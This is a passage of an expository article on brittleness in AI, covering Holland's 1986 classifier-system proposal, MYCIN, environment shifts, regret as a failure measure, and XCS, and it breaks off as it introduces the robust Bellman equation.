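# Brittleness in special-purpose AI: Holland's 1986 concept and whether learned policies fail when their environment changes

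## What brittleness means and how to tell whether a policy has failed

Brittleness, in artificial intelligence, is a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system's designers planned for or its training covered. The computer scientist John Holland used the word in 1986 for AI programs that worked in the conditions their designers expected but failed outside them. Most AI programs then followed rules written by people. Many systems now learn their decision rules through training, and it is not obvious whether learned rules are also brittle. Part of the difficulty is that a system can do worse in a new environment without being at fault, so we need to define failure before we can count failures.

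### A medical program outside its domain

The classic examples of brittleness are expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with many if-then rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, then recommended antibiotics. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reported that MYCIN, when physicians used it as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practising doctors, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

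McCarthy then described what happens if the user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended, because the diarrhoea needs treatment too. The program had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death.

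By "brittle", McCarthy meant that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually give no sign when they have reached its limits. The second problem seems more dangerous. Medicine came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a user who typed in an unfamiliar bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That is a nuisance, but the physician at least knows to look elsewhere. In the cholera case, the program produces an ordinary-looking prescription. McCarthy expected a physician to catch the error, which is reasonable for a program that only gives advice but much less so for one that acts unattended. The example shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they were.

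### What a specialised system takes for granted

MYCIN was a special-purpose system, one built or trained for a single task in one expected range of conditions. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* distinguishes specialising to a task from specialising to an environment. Designers usually have an explicit definition of the task but rarely a complete description of the environment, and their assumptions about the environment end up scattered through the design.

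Horswill's own example was Polly, a robot that gave tours of the AI laboratory at MIT. Polly had to determine which side of its view had more open floor. A fairly general method uses two cameras, matches features between their images and computes distances from the differences. Polly's method needed much less computation. Starting at the bottom of a single image, the program moved up each column of pixels until it found visible texture. The farther it got, the more open floor there was in that direction, and the robot turned towards the column where it got farthest.

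This works because the laboratory floor is flat and its carpet is plain, while the obstacles are not plain and rest on the floor. None of these facts appear in the program's code, except perhaps in a comment. On a patterned carpet, the column would stop at the first stripe, and the program would register open floor as an obstacle. The two-camera method also has a hidden assumption. A plain floor has no features to match, so the method works only if the designer fills the blank region with a flat surface, which happens to be right in offices.

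Horswill called the set of environments in which a system works its habitat. Suppose a general method works in the habitat $H_g$, and a designer simplifies it in $n$ steps, each of which is valid only where some fact $C_i$ about the environment holds. The habitat $H_s$ of the specialised system then satisfies

$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n .$$

The specialised system works wherever the general one works and all the listed assumptions hold. It may also work in some other places by luck. The list is useful because a broken assumption shows which part needs replacing. For a patterned carpet of distinctive colour, Horswill would replace the texture test with a colour test and keep the rest.

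Drawing up that list required someone who understood the mechanism and could prove things about it. A neural network trained on images from the same laboratory might come to depend on the plain carpet just as heavily, but nobody would have a list of what it depended on. Testing can miss such dependence because, as Horswill warned, developers may unconsciously choose test data that fit the hidden assumptions.

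### Policies and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the decision-maker may be in. Polly's steering rule is a policy. The mathematics of finding good ones owes much to Richard Bellman, who coined the term "dynamic programming" in 1950 for a method of working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, as Rust (2018) recounts in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*

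The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice. It consists of states $s$ (the situations), actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the chances that the next state will be $s'$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Bellman equation is then

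$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $V(s)$, the value of state $s$, is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect starting from $s$. For each action, the bracketed expression is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In every state, the best policy takes the action that makes this expression largest.

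The running example is a delivery robot that can take either a ramp, which it crosses without falling nine times in ten, or a long corridor, which is safe but slow. A prompt delivery earns 100, a late delivery earns 65 and a fall earns nothing. With no discounting, the ramp is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the corridor 65, so the best policy takes the ramp. The policy doesn't record the ramp's success rate, so the robot still takes the ramp if that rate changes.

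Real problems are usually larger than this. The computing power needed to solve the equation can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Rust adds that many real decisions are too fuzzy to write down in this form at all. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that Murphy (2024) surveys in *Reinforcement Learning*, avoids some of these difficulties by improving a policy through trial and error. Many of these methods don't represent the transition probabilities explicitly, but the policy still depends on them, much as Polly's program depended on the carpet.

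### What can change

An environment shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy was made and those in which it is used. Researchers sort shifts by where they enter the loop between policy and world, and the lists differ at the edges. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, count noise in a robot's motors as a shift of its own. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as changed dynamics, because the same chosen action now leads somewhere else. They also add cases that other lists tend to miss, such as running the same policy at lower numerical precision. For most purposes five kinds are enough:

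- Changed dynamics: the same action in the same state has different consequences. Someone polishes the ramp, or the robot carries a heavier load.
- Changed observations: the world works as before, but the policy receives different information about it, say from a camera that has slipped out of position.
- Changed rewards: the same outcomes are now worth more or less. The customer stops minding late parcels.
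- Changed opponents. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, swapped Pac-Man's randomly wandering ghosts for ghosts that tend to chase the player. From the player's side this is a change of dynamics, since the ghosts' moves help to fix the next state. It deserves a separate entry because an opponent, unlike a polished ramp, can go looking for a policy's weak spots.
- Events nobody listed, which can enter by any of these routes. The designers' model simply has no place for them.

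The sorting matters because the apparent size of a change is a poor guide to how much it harms a policy. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy, tuned to fit a battery into a computer mouse, under several kinds of disturbance. At the strongest settings, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% with blurred images. Brightness changes altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, yet barely reduced performance. Withstanding one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a policy will withstand others, and Wibowo and colleagues want anyone who claims a policy is robust to name the changes that claim is based on.

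### Risk, ambiguity and unknown unknowns

How much the designers knew about what might happen is a separate matter. If they have watched thousands of crossings and know that the robot falls one time in ten, they face risk, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. The Bellman equation already handles risk by averaging over the possible outcomes.

Now suppose they have watched twenty crossings and seen two falls. One in ten is still the best estimate, but the true rate could easily be 3% or 25%. This uncertainty about which probabilities are right is called ambiguity. A cautious designer can replace the single estimate with an ambiguity set, which contains all the probability distributions the designer treats as possible, and use a robust version of the Bellman equation to plan for the worst distribution in that set.

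Unknown unknowns are possibilities that nobody listed in advance. (Economists also call this Knightian uncertainty, though many use that name for ambiguity as well.) If a builder takes the ramp away, for example, no rate of falls between 3% and 25% describes the result. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons why a bigger model cannot remove the problem. First, nobody can list all of an action's consequences or everything that must hold for it to succeed. A car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but also no potato in the tailpipe. Second, even if a complete model were possible, it would be so complex that fitting it would take an enormous amount of data. Dietterich concluded that every AI system has to act on an incomplete and partly wrong model.

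Dietterich also objected that optimisation often picks a solution at the very edge of what the model allows, where the model is most likely to be wrong. If so, a policy optimised as far as possible for its expected environment may be more vulnerable than a less optimised one when the actual environment differs.

Of MYCIN's two failures, only the one involving Legionnaires' disease came from an unknown unknown for the program's builders. Every physician knew about cholera, but it lay outside the scope the builders had chosen, so a check on scope could have caught that failure.

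### Two baselines for judging failure

The robot's policy scored 90 in its original environment. After someone polished the ramp, the robot crossed it only six times in ten, and the policy's score fell to 60. Has the policy failed?

The robot's score has dropped by 30 points, a third of what it scored at home. But the best possible policy would now score only 65, the value of the long corridor, and the robot is 5 points short of that. This shortfall is the policy's regret, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy for the true environment would earn. No policy could have avoided the other 25 points of the drop.

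If a late delivery earned 85, the verdict would flip. The ramp would still have been the right choice at home (90 against 85), and the score would still fall from 90 to 60, but the regret would be 25. An observer who saw only the two scores could not tell this case from the original. The comparison with the home score is still worth reporting, because the robot's owner is 30 points worse off, but a claim that the policy is brittle has to rest on regret. When the rewards themselves have changed, the home score is no longer in the same units as the new one. There is no agreed threshold for calling a loss "sharp".

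The same problem arises with prediction models in machine learning. In one dataset from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, a model learns to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. A lower score there might only mean that the wheat grows more densely and is harder to pick out. To check this, *WILDS* compares the model with a second one, trained on a mixture that included North American images and also tested on North American fields. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so harder fields do not explain the gap. The benchmark's largest gap, 36.2 points on a dataset of online comments, has no such control. It is the difference between average accuracy over all comments and accuracy on the worst-scoring group, whose comments may be harder for any model to classify.

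Regret is also a sensible measure when an environment is unsolvable. The best policy fails there too, so the policy under test has low regret, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out. If policies are instead judged by their worst score across environments, including one building with no way through gives every robot the same worst score, even one that never moves. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that an agent trained to maximize its worst score gains nothing by raising its score in any environment above the best score attainable in the hardest one.

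Measuring regret requires knowing the best attainable score. In a small Markov decision process, researchers can compute it by solving the Bellman equation again with the new probabilities. In a large one, they usually train a new agent in the changed environment and treat its score as the best attainable, which can be wrong. Bono and colleagues made 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, some by adding random noise to the transition probabilities. They compared agents trained in a noisy variant with agents trained only in the noise-free game, and tested both in the noisy variant. In several cases the agents trained without noise scored higher. On one Pac-Man layout they did so at both noise levels and with both learning algorithms. True regret can never be negative, so the agents trained with noise on that layout cannot have been optimal. The best attainable score is at least as high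 as a retrained agent's score, so regret measured against a retrained agent may be too small.

Regret is also a harsh standard because it compares the robot's policy with the best policy for the polished ramp, which would be chosen by someone who knew about the polish. The robot's designers did not know, and some regret after a surprise is unavoidable. It is often more useful to ask whether another policy, made with the same information, would have had less regret.

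### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built or tested. It can prove that a class of policies must lose some performance, or bound the loss. A proof does not, however, establish whether a particular warehouse or hospital meets the assumptions.

An analyst can calculate the size of the loss using data from a real decision problem. The analyst estimates transition probabilities from the records, solves for the best policy, and then scores that policy under other probabilities consistent with the records. The analyst can calculate regret exactly because every version of the problem can be solved. But the alternative environments are also models, so the result doesn't account for events they leave out.

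Controlled experiments identify causes because the experimenter changes only the friction or the camera, so any difference beyond chance comes from that change. The results cover only the changes that experimenters thought to try, so Horswill's warning about convenient test data applies here. The best attainable score is also usually an estimate from retraining.

Records of deployed systems are the only one of these sources that includes truly unlisted events, but they are also the hardest to interpret. They seldom show what another policy would have done on the same day, and a crash is more likely to leave a report than an uneventful week. It may not even be possible to identify the cause. Wibowo and colleagues call doing so from uncontrolled data an open research problem, and they illustrate the difficulty with a small example. A robot starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7,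 and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows the robot on the left 70% of the time in both periods, so a log of its readings reveals neither change until the robot moves and its movements appear reversed.

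## Holland's 1986 argument and the tests of his classifier systems

John Holland taught at the University of Michigan and is best known for inventing genetic algorithms, search methods that imitate biological evolution. His 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness* proposed that AI programs should keep learning their own rules as long as people use them. The thinking behind the chapter also appears in *Induction* (1986), a book Holland wrote with three colleagues, and in a short paper in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (Grefenstette, 1985). Two of his former doctoral students discuss it in a retrospective (Forrest and Mitchell, 2016).

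### Rules that are never finished

Holland believed that the world keeps producing situations nobody has met before. He called this perpetual novelty and concluded that adaptation has no end point. Forrest and Mitchell report that he thought a system in stable equilibrium was "essentially dead".

The programmers of an expert system such as MYCIN, with the experts they consult, fix its rules and the weight each rule carries before anyone uses it. David Goldberg, an engineer who built one of the first applications of Holland's ideas, gave piloting an aircraft as an example of a task this approach cannot handle. A pilot may have to land in weather he has never faced, or with equipment that has failed in a new way. Designers cannot list every such situation, let alone prescribe a response to each.

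If nobody can list the situations in advance, the system has to learn about them as they arise. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *Much coming from little*, said that builders of expert systems extract knowledge by asking an expert many questions, whereas Holland wanted the system to learn from experience.

A program that learns by rewriting its rules after each surprise can destroy rules that worked, and most new rules are bad. Holland therefore made the rules compete. Rules with a good record control the system in familiar situations, while new rules "wait gracefully in the wings" as guesses about what to do in unfamiliar ones. He hoped this would let the system adjust to a changed environment without losing what it had already learned.

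*Induction* explicitly claimed that these mechanisms allow performance and learning without the brittleness of most expert systems, a claim Bull and Kovacs quote in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. It combines two different benefits. A rule general enough to cover an unfamiliar situation can prevent a loss when conditions change, while learning from feedback can only shorten a loss that has already begun. A system that recovers well could therefore still be brittle if every change first causes a large loss.

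### How a classifier system works

Holland called his if-then rules "classifiers", and a classifier system is a population of them, typically a few hundred. The system works entirely with short strings of symbols. Detectors turn the state of the world into a binary message such as 101. A rule's condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. The condition 1#1 matches 101 and 111, and 1## matches every three-digit message that starts with 1.

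Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The detectors put a message about the environment on the message list, a shared short-term memory.
2. The system compares every rule with the messages on the list. The rules whose conditions match form the match set.
3. Rules in the match set bid against one another. The winners post messages of their own, which other rules can match on the next cycle, and one of these messages may trigger an external action.
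4. Each winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages it matched. If the environment delivers a reward, it goes to the rules responsible for the latest action.
5. Every so often, a genetic algorithm makes new rules out of strong old ones.

The bids and payments are just arithmetic on a number that each rule carries, its strength $S$, which estimates how useful the rule has been. The bid is

$$\text{bid} = c \times \text{specificity} \times S ,$$

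where $c$ is a small constant. Specificity measures how much the condition demands. Holland's 1985 paper counts the positions that are not #, while Bull and Kovacs use the fraction of such positions. (For conditions of equal length, the difference only rescales $c$.) Holland included specificity on the broad assumption that a rule requiring more information is more likely to be relevant. A rule that wins loses its bid and gains whatever it receives, so

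$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \text{bid} + \text{receipts}.$$

This scheme is the bucket brigade, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. It addresses the hard problem of rewarding an early action whose benefit comes only later. Suppose the delivery robot has one rule for opening a door and another for handing over the parcel, and only the handover earns a reward. The door rule posts a message that the handover rule matches, so the handover rule passes its bid to the door rule. As the handover rule gains strength, its bids rise, and the door rule receives more too. A third rule might post the same message without opening the door. It would gradually lose strength, because it would give up its own bid and often get nothing back when the robot failed to reach the customer.

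The method needs no record of long sequences, but credit moves back only one step per repetition, so Holland acknowledged that a rule $n$ steps before the reward needs about $n$ repetitions to benefit. His fix was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan such as going home. That rule collects part of the reward at the end. The next time the plan begins, it passes some of that reward to the rule that started the plan.

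The bucket brigade only rates existing rules. The genetic algorithm creates new ones by picking two parents, favouring strong rules, then cutting both at the same random position and swapping the ends. Bull and Kovacs give the example of 000:000 and 111:111, with the condition before the colon and the action after it. A cut after the second position produces 001:111 and 110:000. The algorithm also occasionally changes a symbol at random. The offspring replace existing rules, usually weak ones. Recombining pieces of successful rules is meant to produce better new rules than generating strings at random.

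Goldberg tested this kind of search separately, on the problem of setting ten compressors along a gas pipeline. There were about 1.1 trillion possible settings. Other researchers had already solved the problem by dynamic programming, so Goldberg knew the best answer. In each of three runs, the genetic algorithm came close to it after about 1,050 evaluations.

Holland expected the two processes together to produce default hierarchies. A default rule is general and often wrong, but right often enough to survive. An exception is a more specific rule that covers some of the default's errors. When the exception wins the bidding, it keeps the default from losing strength through a mistake, and so helps the default survive. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Defaults are also Holland's main protection against a sudden loss, because they give the system some response to situations that no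 specific rule covers.

### What happens when the exception stops paying

Suppose a 1 in the first position of a message means that the delivery robot is carrying a parcel, and a 1 in the third means that the ramp is wet. The default rule, 1##, sends a loaded robot up the ramp. The exception, 1#1, sends it along the corridor when the ramp is wet. The default has strength 90, the exception has strength 60, and $c$ is 0.1. Specificity is the fraction of positions that are not #, and the highest bid wins.

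On a wet day the message is 101 and both rules match. The default bids 0.1 × 1/3 × 90 = 3. The exception bids 0.1 × 2/3 × 60 = 4, so the robot takes the corridor. Then someone locks the corridor. The exception keeps winning for a while, but it earns nothing and loses a fifteenth of its strength at each use:

| Unpaid uses | Strength of the exception | Its bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 3.73 |
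| 2 | 52.3 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 45.5 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 42.5 | 2.83 |

After five failed deliveries, the default outbids the exception and the robot tries the wet ramp, without a programmer stepping in. The exception keeps most of its strength. If the ramp then becomes impassable and the default earns no reward, its bid falls from 3 to 2.90 and then to 2.80, and after two failures the robot returns to the corridor. Holland wanted a system that could adjust like this without forgetting what it had learned.

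By the same arithmetic, if the corridor opens again while taking the ramp is still rewarded, the default rule keeps winning and the robot never discovers that the corridor is open. Many versions of the classifier system avoid this by choosing winners at random, with chances proportional to their bids. But then the exception would have won only four times in seven on wet days before the change, when it was plainly the better rule.

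Specificity also has no effect on a rule's bid in the long run. A rule's strength stops changing when its average receipts equal its bid, so the bid settles at whatever the rule earns per use. The exception in this example keeps outbidding the default only because it earns 4 per use and the default earns 3. If both earned 3, their bids would end up tied, and the hierarchy of defaults and exceptions would depend on chance.

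Partial failures are slower to register. Take the robot from the earlier example, whose ramp was worth 90 until someone polished it and 60 afterwards, with the corridor at 65. Suppose that one rule chooses the ramp and another the corridor, that their bids have settled at 90 and 65, and that each rule pays a fifteenth of its strength per use. If every crossing paid exactly the new average, the ramp rule's bid after $n$ crossings would be

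$$60 + 30 \times \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^n .$$

It drops below 65 after 26 crossings. By then the robot has fallen about ten times and accumulated 130 points of regret. Learning helps, since a policy that never learned would keep losing 5 points per trip, but the robot learns about the polish by falling.

### Cyc and the case for supplying knowledge by hand

Falling ten times may be acceptable for a robot carrying parcels, but a medical program cannot learn by repeated failure that antibiotics alone do not save cholera patients. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, offered a remedy that did not depend on failing first. Lenat also wanted to cure brittleness, but he blamed it on a lack of common sense. His staff set out to write down everyday knowledge by hand, in a formal language that a program could reason with, so that a specialised program could fall back on it at the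 limits of its expertise. MYCIN might have flagged a problem with its own prescription if it had been able to use the fact that a patient who dies cannot finish a course of tablets.

Cyc's weakness is that somebody has to think of each fact, or at least of premises from which the program can derive it. Holland doubted that anyone could, because of perpetual novelty. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* goes further, arguing that people's everyday understanding does not consist of rules and features at all, so no number of written facts would capture it.

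That objection also bears on Holland's work. A classifier system discovers its own rules, but the rules refer to features that a designer chose when building the detectors. If no digit of the message reports whether the ramp is polished, the system can learn that the ramp has become worse on average, but not to avoid it on polished days and use it on others, unless some other digit happens to correlate with the polish. Some of the dependence on the designer's foresight has moved from the rules to the detectors.

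### Goldberg's pipeline controller

Goldberg then gave a complete classifier system control of a simulated gas pipeline, where customer demand varied with the time of day and the weather. At each step the system received one message with the flows, pressures, temperature, time and season, each encoded in one or two bits. It chose one of four flow rates and flagged any suspected leak. A separate training subroutine rewarded each response according to its quality.

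The system started with random rules. Under normal winter and summer conditions it outperformed random choices, and it did better with the genetic algorithm than with only its original rules. The difference grew when the simulation included leaks. The version without the genetic algorithm raised the alarm for a larger share of the leaks, but only because it raised the alarm so often. With the genetic algorithm, the share of leaks detected rose over time while false alarms fell.

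This was a weak test of brittleness, although it was an achievement for a program that began with no knowledge of pipelines. Goldberg had written the leaks into the simulation, set their probability and included them in the trainer's scoring, so the system was learning to handle conditions he had already specified. It also had a trainer at every step. In the field, a person or another program would have to keep judging the controller's alarms, and would also have to recognise the new kind of problem.

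### Wilson's artificial animal

Stewart Wilson, a researcher at the Rowland Institute for Science, used a simplified classifier system to control a simulated animal, which he called an animat. The animat moved one cell at a time around a grid of 18 rows and 58 columns containing food, trees and empty space. It sensed only the eight neighbouring cells, each encoded as two digits. Each trial began with the animat in a random empty cell and ended when it found food.

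Moving at random, the animat needed about 41 steps on average. After 8,000 trials of learning, it needed between 4 and 5. The shortest possible routes averaged 2.2 steps, but finding them every time would require seeing the whole grid. The animat had no information until it stood next to something, so its average was closer to the best it could have achieved than to 2.2.

Wilson then switched off the genetic algorithm and left the rest running, including a mechanism that wrote a new rule whenever no existing one matched. Performance was almost as good, but the rules were less general. Each covered fewer situations, so the average number of steps between uses of a given rule stayed at about 270, compared with 116 when the genetic algorithm was on.

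The result matters for Holland's argument because generality was supposed to protect against change. Wilson expected general rules to carry over to a somewhat different woods, or to one that changed slowly. He had measured generality for that reason but noted that he had not yet tested the prediction. In the woods where the animat trained, the general rules, which were the genetic algorithm's main product, made almost no difference to the animat's score.

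Wilson's choice of settings also showed a trade-off between reacting quickly and staying steady. Each use of a rule in the animat deducted a fifth of the rule's strength. When he doubled that share, performance became more erratic because recent luck had too much influence. The delivery robot faces the same trade-off. If each use deducted a fifth of a rule's strength instead of a fifteenth, the robot would abandon the polished ramp after about nine crossings instead of 26. But two unlucky falls in a row on the *unpolished* ramp would lower that rule's bid from 90 to 57.6, below the corridor's 65, and the robot would abandon a good route. With the slower setting, that would take five falls in a row. The designer has to choose the setting in advance, and no single setting suits both a stable world and a changing one.

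Holland's rules could stay in reserve only if the system had room to keep them. The woods presented 92 distinct scenes, and Wilson used 400 rules. With much smaller populations, the animat kept losing moves it seemed to have learned well, because the system sometimes deleted every rule for a scene to make room for new ones. This forgetting was much less noticeable above roughly four rules per scene. Wilson also reduced the strength of matching rules, typically by 5%, each time the animat chose a different move from the one they proposed. At that rate, a rule left over from an earlier environment would lose about half its strength after 14 such occasions.

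### Why the original design disappointed

Other researchers had trouble getting Holland's full system to behave as he had envisaged. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, writes that numerous modifications failed to fix this and that interest waned. Wilson and Goldberg reviewed the difficulties in 1989. Long chains of rules were fragile, since each rule had to survive until credit reached it. Default hierarchies were hard to form and keep. A central conflict in the design was that the rules had to cooperate to solve a task while the genetic algorithm made them compete for places in the population.

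In a mathematical study from the same year, which Bull and Kovacs describe, Smith and Valenzuela-Rendón modelled all 18 possible rules with two-symbol conditions and one-digit actions on three simple logical tasks. A standard genetic algorithm could not maintain the complete set of rules that the tasks needed, because it converged on the rules that typically earned the most reward. When similar rules had to share their rewards, full sets survived in two of the three tasks. Restricting which rules could mate helped with the remaining task, but then one of the others lost its full set.

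Overgeneral rules are the problem most relevant to brittleness. Suppose the robot is in situation A 90% of the time and in situation B the other 10%. Turning left brings a reward of 100 in A and nothing in B, where turning right would bring 30. A rule that always turns left averages 90, while a correct rule for B averages only 30, so the overgeneral rule outbids it in B and may drive it out of the population.

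In the original environment, the best policy would average 93 and the robot averages 90, a regret of only 3. If the mix changes so that B occurs 80% of the time, the best policy would average 44 and the robot 20, which raises its regret to 24. The overgeneral rule's strength will eventually fall, but if the correct rule for B has died out, the system has to discover it again. The learning process itself produced this brittle policy, and the policy's good average score in the original environment hid the fault.

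### ZCS and XCS

Wilson responded with two redesigns. ZCS, the "zeroth-level" classifier system of 1994, dropped the message list and the bidding. It grouped matching rules by the action they recommended, picked an action according to the rules' strength, and discounted the credit passed back to earlier rules, which favored shorter routes to a reward. Early results were good but not optimal. Later researchers got optimal performance from ZCS on several well-known test problems, though Bull adds that it seemed particularly sensitive to some of its settings.

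XCS, from 1995, changed what the genetic algorithm selects for. In Holland's design and in ZCS, rules that earn more reproduce more. In XCS, rules reproduce according to how accurately they predict what they will earn. Each rule keeps a prediction $p$ and an average error $\varepsilon$. When it receives a payoff $R$, the system updates them by

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \varepsilon + \beta\,(|R-p| - \varepsilon), \qquad p \leftarrow p + \beta\,(R-p),$$

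where $\beta$ sets the speed of learning. A rule whose error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$ has accuracy 1. Above the tolerance, its accuracy is $\alpha(\varepsilon_0/\varepsilon)^\nu$, which falls steeply as the error grows. The rule's fitness depends on its accuracy relative to that of the other rules recommending the same action.

The rule that always turns left predicts 90 and receives either 100 or 0, so its average error is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. With $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\nu = 5$, its accuracy is about 0.00000005. A rule that turns right in B predicts 30 and receives 30, so its accuracy is 1. A rule that turns left in B also has accuracy 1, because it correctly predicts 0. XCS keeps both of these rules for B, along with accurate rules for A, and picks the action with the higher prediction in each situation.

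Wilson explained in 1995 how XCS also favours general rules. It runs the genetic algorithm among rules that apply to the same situation and recommend the same action. Of two equally accurate rules, the more general one applies more often, so it gets more chances to reproduce and eventually displaces the other. XCS therefore tends towards rules that are as general as they can be while staying accurate. Bull and Kovacs report that researchers have since used XCS successfully in data mining, robotics and control. Martin Butz showed in 2006 that XCS can, with high probability, learn a certain class of logical formulas in a reasonable amount of time, though that guarantee is for a target that does not change.

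Selecting for accuracy has a drawback in noisy environments. On the unpolished ramp, the robot receives a reward of 100 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, by chance. The ramp rule's error is again 18, the same as the overgeneral rule's. More specific rules can remove the left-turning rule's error, but no rule can predict the outcome on the ramp, so XCS would penalise the ramp rule for an error that can't be removed. This may partly explain why, as Bull notes, ZCS has outperformed XCS in some noisy environments.

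Dropping the message list also limited XCS. *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (2020) points out that without the list, XCS suits only Markov environments, where the current input contains all the information the system needs. Later researchers added forms of memory to XCS, with some success on mazes in which different places look alike.

### Experiments in which the task changed

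Most of these tests measured learning in a fixed environment, and only a few changed the task partway through. The oldest of those few used CS-1, the first working classifier system, which Holland built with Judith Reitman in 1978. They trained it on a maze with seven locations and two actions, then moved it to a larger maze, which it learned faster than an untrained copy.

This benefit is real but modest. Bull's analysis of the inputs indicates that small changes to good general rules for the first maze produce good rules for the second, so the old rules were a convenient starting point. The result also concerns speed of learning, whereas brittleness concerns performance on the first few attempts, which can be terrible even when a system learns the new maze quickly. Because the mazes are fairly similar, the result provides little evidence about environments where the old rules are misleading.

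The most relevant comparison is Hartley's (1999) *Accuracy-based fitness allows similar performance to humans*, which tested XCS against NEWBOOLE on static and changing classification tasks. NEWBOOLE is a descendant of Wilson's animat that keeps mainly the rules that give correct answers. According to Bull, the two were competitive on a standard set of classification problems, but XCS had an advantage in some forms of changing task because of its complete map of situations, actions and rewards.

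A likely explanation is that XCS also keeps accurate rules about bad actions. If turning right in B becomes worthless and turning left becomes correct, XCS already has a rule for each action and only needs to revise the two predictions. A system that had discarded its rules for wrong answers would have to create a rule for turning left. If so, the advantage should be greatest when the new task rearranges the rewards among familiar situations, and should shrink when the situations are new.

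That is better evidence for Holland's idea than anything from the 1980s, but it supports only part of his claim. Classifier systems can recover from some changes without a programmer, and they recover better when they are designed to retain more information than they currently need. None of these experiments shows that they avoid the initial loss of performance. Recovery also requires a continuing supply of reward, tolerable failures, and an environment that changes more slowly than the system can adapt its rules. An expert system doesn't need these conditions if its designers correctly anticipated its environment.

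More recent writers differ on how much classifier systems have achieved. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends XCS for machines that must adapt while running, partly because people can read its rules, which they cannot do with a deep neural network. *A Layered Learning Approach* (2020) still treats continuous learning on practical tasks as a future goal. Forrest and Mitchell describe classifier systems as an early method that foreshadowed today's more popular kinds of reinforcement learning. Continual learning in neural networks has a problem similar to the forgetting that Wilson saw in his animat.

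Unlisted events remain the hardest case, as Wilson's woods illustrate. The animat's detectors describe every object with two digits, and food is 11. If a poisonous berry appeared that also registered as 11, the animat would walk up and eat it. With enough bad experiences, it could become less likely to eat objects coded 11, or learn to avoid them in certain surroundings, but it could not form a rule that distinguished the berry from the food by its code.

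## Dynamic programming when the probabilities are ambiguous

Holland's classifier systems adjusted to a changed environment only after they had lost reward in it. Economists and engineers developed a method that prepares for changes in advance. The designer lists every set of transition probabilities that seems possible and picks the policy whose worst result across all of them is best. This guarantees a minimum result in every environment on the list, but the policy may earn less in favorable environments than another policy would.

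### From Ellsberg's urn to maxmin choice

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment about bets on an urn. In one version, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a blue one, but many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second that it is above.

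The choices make sense for someone who looks at the worst case. Red has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while the chance of blue could be zero. "Blue or green" always has a two-in-three chance, while the chance of "red or green" could be as low as one in three. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a theory of maxmin choice. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they worked out each option's lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions, then took the option for which it was highest.

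Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent came to a similar rule from control engineering, where designers had long built controllers to tolerate errors in their models of the machines. Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker has one model, suspects it is somewhat wrong, and wants a policy that still works under other models the data cannot easily rule out.

The economists' work explained why a person might choose cautiously, but it was less useful for practical problems such as running a warehouse. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) noted that the economists had not said how to select the set of distributions or how to solve the resulting problem efficiently. Operations researchers had studied uncertain transition probabilities since at least 1973, but Iyengar pointed out that they had not explained where their sets came from either. The journal version of his paper appeared in 2005,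 the same year as Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, which covers much of the same material.

### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary Markov decision process has one distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for each state and action. A robust Markov decision process has an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ instead. The robust Bellman equation is

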